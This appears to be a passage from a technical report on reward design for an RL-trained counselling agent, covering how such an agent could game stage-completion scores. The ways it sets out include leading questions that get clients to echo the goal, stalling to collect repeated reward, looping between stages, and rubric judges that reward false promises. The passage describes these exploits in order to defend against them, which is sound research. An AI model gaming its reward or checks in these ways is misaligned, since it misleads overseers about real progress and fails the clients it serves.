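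| Rule | Echo | Real completion |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.83, passes | 0.66, fails |
| Lower of the two | 0.65, fails | 0.375, fails |
| Entailment alone | 0.65, fails | 0.95, passes |

Changing the threshold wouldn't fix the first two rules. Both score the echo higher than the real completion, so any threshold low enough to pass the honest client would also pass the echo.

Taking the lower of the similarity and entailment scores stops extra similarity from making up for weak entailment. But the real completion scores low on similarity, so its score would rise only if the client used more of the goal's wording. An agent trained on this rule would learn to get clients who had already met the goal to use that wording.

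Entailment alone succeeds here because the echo in this invented example scores only 0.65. Echoes assert that the goal is met, so a real entailment model might give one 0.95, and then none of these rules would both reject the echo and pass the honest reply. Dropping similarity also removes a safeguard against off-topic replies that the entailment model accepts by mistake. A reasonable compromise is to require an entailment probability of at least 0.8 and a raw cosine similarity of at least, perhaps, 0.35. This low minimum would still block many irrelevant replies, and similarity above it would not increase the reward.

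### Changing what the entailment model compares

A builder can estimate the probability that each reply entails each of two opposed sentences, such as "Client agrees to all homework" and "Client declines some homework", and subtract the second probability from the first. This helps with partial denials such as "I agree to all the homework except the diary". That reply might get 0.80 for agreeing because of the shared words, but if it also gets 0.70 for declining, its score is only 0.10. A refusal would score well below zero and a change of subject about zero, so the counsellor could also tell them apart and respond better.

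Dividing the score for agreeing by the sum of the agreeing and declining scores, instead of subtracting the declining score from it, would be a mistake. A remark about the weather might get 0.02 for agreeing and 0.005 for declining. Division would give it 80%, which would pass, while subtraction gives it only 0.015.

Opposed sentences don't catch echoes, because a reply that echoes doesn't refuse anything. They also suit some goals better than others. For example, a client who avoids answering the mood check neither gives a rating nor refuses to, so neither sentence would fit the reply.

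An entailment model is much more likely to recognise indirect acceptance if the premise includes the counsellor's question, as in "The counsellor asked whether the client would go for a walk this week. The client answered: I could do Tuesday." Including the question also means that "Yes" can get different scores after different questions.

The drawback is that the counsellor's words now affect the score directly. "So do you agree to all the homework?" puts nearly the whole goal into the premise, which could raise the entailment probability whatever the client answers. To correct this, a builder could score the same question with a fixed, noncommittal answer such as "I'm not sure" and subtract that score from the original. If the leading question gets 0.50 with the noncommittal answer and 0.90 with the client's "Yes", the client's answer adds 0.40. An open question might get 0.05 with the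 noncommittal answer and 0.85 with "I'll text Sam tonight", a difference of 0.80. The correction depends on the entailment model, which was trained on pairs of statements and may score a question and answer inaccurately.

A leading question can also raise the similarity score by supplying words that make the client's reply resemble the goal. To correct for this, the software could find which of the goal's important words appear in the reply and reduce the score by the fraction of them that the counsellor used first. If the client says "I agree to all the homework" after the leading question, the score falls to zero because the counsellor had already used both important words, "agree" and "homework".

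*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applies a stricter rule to simulated customers, counting a piece of information as communicated only if the customer states or confirms it before the agent supplies it. That rule suits a travel date, but a client can't agree to a walk until somebody has suggested one. A counselling version should therefore deduct only the goal sentence's wording, not the walk or the day. It would still miss synonyms. If a counsellor asks "Are you on board with the tasks?", the client may answer "I'm on board with all the tasks", which also borrows the counsellor's wording.

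### Rewarding progress once

An agent that earns reward after every exchange can collect more by prolonging a stage, even if each score is accurate. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a credit rule that never rewards the same progress twice. Its agents do household tasks, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away, in a simulated home described in text. An agent makes eight attempts at each task. Ordinarily, a failed attempt earns nothing even if most of its steps were right, so Xu and colleagues compare its steps with those of the longest successful attempt.

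A cross-encoder gives each pair of steps a similarity $M$ between 0 and 1. A failed attempt's step that matches step $j$ of the successful attempt earns

$$r = \frac{\max(0,\; M - 0.4)}{0.6}$$

if $M$ is at least 0.6 and $j$ lies beyond every step that has already earned credit. A similarity of 0.7 earns 0.5, and a perfect match earns 1. Matching the same step again earns nothing, so the total can't exceed the number of steps in the successful attempt. The table shows the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

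| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base method, no extra credit | 86.7% ± 1.7 |
| Extra credit, repeats allowed | 90.1% ± 1.6 |
| Forward-only credit, steps in order of time | 90.4% ± 2.0 |
| Forward-only credit, steps reordered (default) | 93.7% ± 4.1 |

The default method also raised success on an online shopping task from 65.0% to 74.8%, and it improved a 7-billion-parameter model's results by almost 5 points on both tasks. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper, but Xu and colleagues used the same settings.

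It's less clear that the forward-only rule is responsible. It adds 3.6 points over the version that allows repeats, and with three runs each and this much variation, that could be chance. The default also processes steps in an order left over from balancing the workload across processors. When Xu and colleagues processed them in order of time, which is the natural choice for a conversation, the forward-only rule did hardly better than allowing repeats. (They didn't test repeated credit in order of time, so the comparison isn't exact.)

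Most of the matches were also easier than they would be in a counselling session. In a sample from early training, 74% of the credited steps were identical to a step in a successful attempt. Two clients will rarely give identical replies, so a counselling version would depend on looser matches. Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement on maths and code, where a wrong step can closely resemble a right one. Telling an echo from a completed stage seems closer to that problem than to matching steps in a simulated house.

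A simpler version for dialogue would reward only improvement on the best completion score so far in the stage. Replies scoring 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 would earn 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, for a total of 0.6 rather than the 1.8 they would earn if every score counted in full. Stalling would increase the total only when an extra reply beat the previous best score. But an echo that scored 0.95 on the first exchange would still earn nearly all the available reward at once.

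### Charging for lost ground

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, also takes reward away when progress is lost. Wan and colleagues' bonus for learning about a user was one example. The method gives every state $s$ of the conversation a potential $\Phi(s)$, which could be the current completion score. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

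to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 earns 0.4 and a fall back to 0.3 costs 0.4, so the loop earns nothing. Over a longer conversation, the potentials in the middle cancel in the same way, leaving only the last one minus the first. With DeepSAGE's discount of 1% per step, the loop from 0.3 to 0.7 and back loses about 0.006.

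Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, as Xu and colleagues note. A builder could therefore use the easily computed completion score as the potential and give the real reward at the end of the session, based on a human label or a more careful judge. If the potential drops to zero when the session ends, the agent loses whatever reward it gained by raising the completion score, so prompting an echo would bring only a temporary gain.

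That protection applies to the best policy, and a short training run may end long before the agent finds it. Shaping also can't correct errors in the main reward. If the main reward is the completion score, the best policy still exploits them.

Each new stage has a new goal, so the completion score might fall from 0.85 to 0.10 just after a client succeeds, and the agent would lose 0.75 in reward for moving on. Adding the number of stages already passed to the potential fixes this. When the client passes the third stage, for example, the potential would rise from 2.85 to 3.10. Forced transitions shouldn't count as passes, or the agent could earn reward by waiting for the turn limit.

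Penalising repetition is an older defence against stalling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) rewarded a chatbot for making its consecutive turns different. The reward was the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the turns, so a cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of about 0.11 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 1.20. This would discourage a counsellor from repeating one question, but sometimes the counsellor should ask again, such as when the client hasn't given a mood rating. The penalty also doesn't catch a leading question that the client echoes the first time, because the counsellor has no need to repeat it.

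### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A builder with more data or computing power can replace a score that compares replies to a goal sentence. In *DeepPsy-Agent*, for example, Chen and Sun (2025) trained a classifier on 30,000 conversations from a psychological hotline to detect nine signals that an emotional-support conversation should change stage, such as a move from insight to action or the start of a crisis. Because it learns from real conversations, a classifier like this could learn that "I could do Tuesday" means the person has accepted a suggestion.

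Chen and Sun report an accuracy of 98.2%, but they don't describe the test or give the frequency of each signal. If only 2% of turns contained a signal, a classifier that never detected one would be 98% accurate. They also don't report training an agent to raise the classifier's output, so its resistance to gaming is unknown.

Their system can return to an earlier stage, which DeepSAGE can't. It goes back to exploration if a user keeps avoiding the source of their stress, and to insight if a user resists a suggestion. This makes a wrong decision to move on easier to correct. But an agent rewarded for every stage it completes could move back and forth to collect the reward repeatedly, so the system needs a credit rule that gives no extra reward for these loops.

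In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2024), Deng, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge goals from the whole conversation. In their emotional-support task, the model chose one of four answers about the patient: feeling worse (−1), feeling the same (−0.5), feeling better (0.5) or issue solved (1). They sampled ten answers after each exchange and averaged the values. Each exchange that didn't end the conversation carried a penalty of 0.1, so stalling reduced the total reward.

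Using a 2023 version of ChatGPT as the judge, Deng and colleagues measured an F1 of 93.4 out of 100 against human labels with ten answers from the judge, and 88.2 with one. This was good agreement for an older model, but the labels tested the judge's choice among the answers, not the threshold for success. The goal counted as completed when the average score reached 0.5. The answer "No, but the Patient feels better" is worth 0.5, so ten judgements that the issue wasn't solved could count as success. Their appendix instead requires an average above 0.5, in which case one "solved" and nine of those answers would be enough.

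The same judge supplied the reward and the reported success rate. On emotional support, the success rate was 0.77 for an ordinary prompted model and 0.85 for the trained agent. Human annotators preferred the trained agent to three rivals overall, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. But they found it less comforting than one of those rivals: it won 14% of the comparisons and lost 27%. A success rate based on solving the patient's issue wouldn't show that difference.

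### Tracking each part of a goal

A goal-state tracker divides a goal into parts and updates each part's status after every turn. Mehri and colleagues built one to keep simulated customers from forgetting their instructions. A language model reads the conversation and marks each task as incomplete, attempted or complete. "Attempted" means the customer has tried properly but can't finish for reasons outside their control.

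A tracker that records progress on each goal could repair several weaknesses in DeepSAGE's gate. In the mood check, it could record the rating from one reply and "nothing to add" from the next. In the homework stage, it could list the walk and the diary separately, so a client who agreed to everything except the diary would complete one part and leave the other open. If a client can't name their mood after several tries, the tracker could mark the goal as "attempted", and the counsellor could move on without recording it as met.

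Mehri and colleagues improved their simulated customers' success at following instructions by up to 14.1 percentage points. They used the tracker first to guide the customers' replies and then to reward them. The tracker also measured the improvement, though human annotators checked its assessments. The results concern the consistency of simulated customers, so they don't show how well a tracker would control a counselling session.

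A tracker can also preserve a mistake if it never reopens a part it has marked as agreed. The homework, for example, would stay marked as agreed even if the client later admitted they probably won't do it. The tracker also reads both sides of the conversation, so a counsellor's "Great, so you've agreed to everything" could influence the status. Requiring the tracker to cite the client's own words would help, unless the client is only repeating what the counsellor said.

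Sharma and colleagues use a tracker in a search for difficult customers. Their program repeatedly rewrites the instructions for planning a customer's turns and keeps the versions that make the agent fail. It penalises conversations in which the customer withholds required information or stops pursuing the assigned goal. The search used only 20 conversations per task. On retail tasks, the estimated chance that an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash would succeed in four attempts out of four fell from 0.32 with standard customers to 0.10 with those found by the search.

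A builder could use the same kind of search to test the completion score, looking for clients who pass the gate while the tracker still marks the goal incomplete. People would then read the conversations it found. This could expose ways to game the score before training begins, but it would miss any reply that both the score and the tracker overrate.

### Rubrics and how agents exploit them

The customer-service rubric in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* penalises both skipping a stage and stalling. An agent stalls if it keeps apologising or asking redundant questions after the customer has provided enough information. The rubric needs both penalties because an agent penalised only for skipping could avoid the penalty by never moving on, and one penalised only for stalling could avoid it by moving on immediately.

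The paper tested what happens when the rubric is the only reward. Compared with the full method, which also rewarded customer satisfaction and limited spending on vouchers, the rubric-only agent scored slightly higher on the logic of its conversations (10.21 out of 12 against 10.07). But simulated customers were less satisfied (2.42 on a five-point scale against 2.74), and the agent gave vouchers in 41.2% of conversations instead of 30.8%. This shows that following a sensible rubric can leave customers less satisfied, but it doesn't prove gaming, since the agent may simply have had no incentive to satisfy customers or limit costs.

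A language model also has to apply the rubric correctly. In the paper's worked example, an agent tells an angry customer that it will send an update when the order leaves the restaurant. Its instructions forbid such promises because it can only reply in the current chat. The rubric gives zero for general quality if the agent promises something it can't do, but the judge gave 100%. If it made that mistake often, training would encourage false promises that calm the customer down.

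*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer evidence of gaming in a model trained to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the reward from the judge's marks rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve.

Two changes to the reward make it harder to collect high rewards by perfecting one trick. The first replaced absolute marks with comparisons, so a story's reward on a criterion was the share of other stories in its group that the judge ranked below it. A story that beat two of the three others earned 0.67. The second change was to start with one criterion and add another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always got half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest equally.

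With a 4-billion-parameter model, stories from the new method beat the untrained model's in 73.9% of comparisons, while stories from training with a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training reward, judged these comparisons. Human readers also preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

A counselling agent could learn from comparisons too. The training program might try several questions at the same point in a conversation and have a judge compare the client's replies. But if every reply is an echo, the judge will still rank one of them best. Comparisons also don't show whether the best reply is good enough to end the stage, so the gate would still need an absolute check.

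### Limiting the search

Every scoring method makes some errors, so it also helps to limit how far training can move the model to exploit them. A common limit is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to a weight $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely a reply has become during training. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* sets it to 0.005, but neither tested the penalty's effect.

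At those strengths, the penalty might do little to stop a trick that raises the reward. If the starting model would ask a particular leading question once in a thousand times and the trained model always asks it, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9. With $\beta$ at 0.01, that is 0.069. If the question raises the completion score from 0.50 to 0.95 and that score is the reward, the agent still gains about 0.38 after the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which is larger than the 0.45 increase in reward.

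A strong penalty also stops the model from finding useful questions, because it penalises a rare question that helps clients answer honestly as much as an equally rare one that games the score. In the summarisation experiment of Roit and colleagues, doubling the penalty removed more than half of the gain in factual accuracy. The penalty also can't correct faults in the starting model. If DeepSAGE's counsellor model asked leading questions before training, the penalty would help preserve that behaviour.

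Early stopping means ending training before gaming outweighs improvement. The training reward doesn't show when to stop. In Motwani and colleagues' experiment with a fixed rubric, it kept rising after the stories had stopped getting better. A builder therefore has to pause training regularly and measure progress another way, and pauses that are far apart may miss the best point. Gaming can also start late, as it did with Wang and colleagues' critique-writing judge, so a good result halfway through doesn't make the rest of the run safe.

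A held-out judge scores the agent's conversations but never supplies its reward, so it can provide a separate measurement. It should use a different model from the training score and also read different text. A second entailment model that compares the reply with the goal could overrate the same replies that echo the goal. A judge that reads the whole stage and has to quote the client's mood rating would find no rating to quote in "I have given you my mood information".

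The held-out judge loses some of its independence when the builder uses its scores to decide when to stop training. The agent never trained on those scores, but keeping the version with the highest one still selects for them. The final evaluation therefore needs new conversations and human labels that were not used to train the agent or choose the version.
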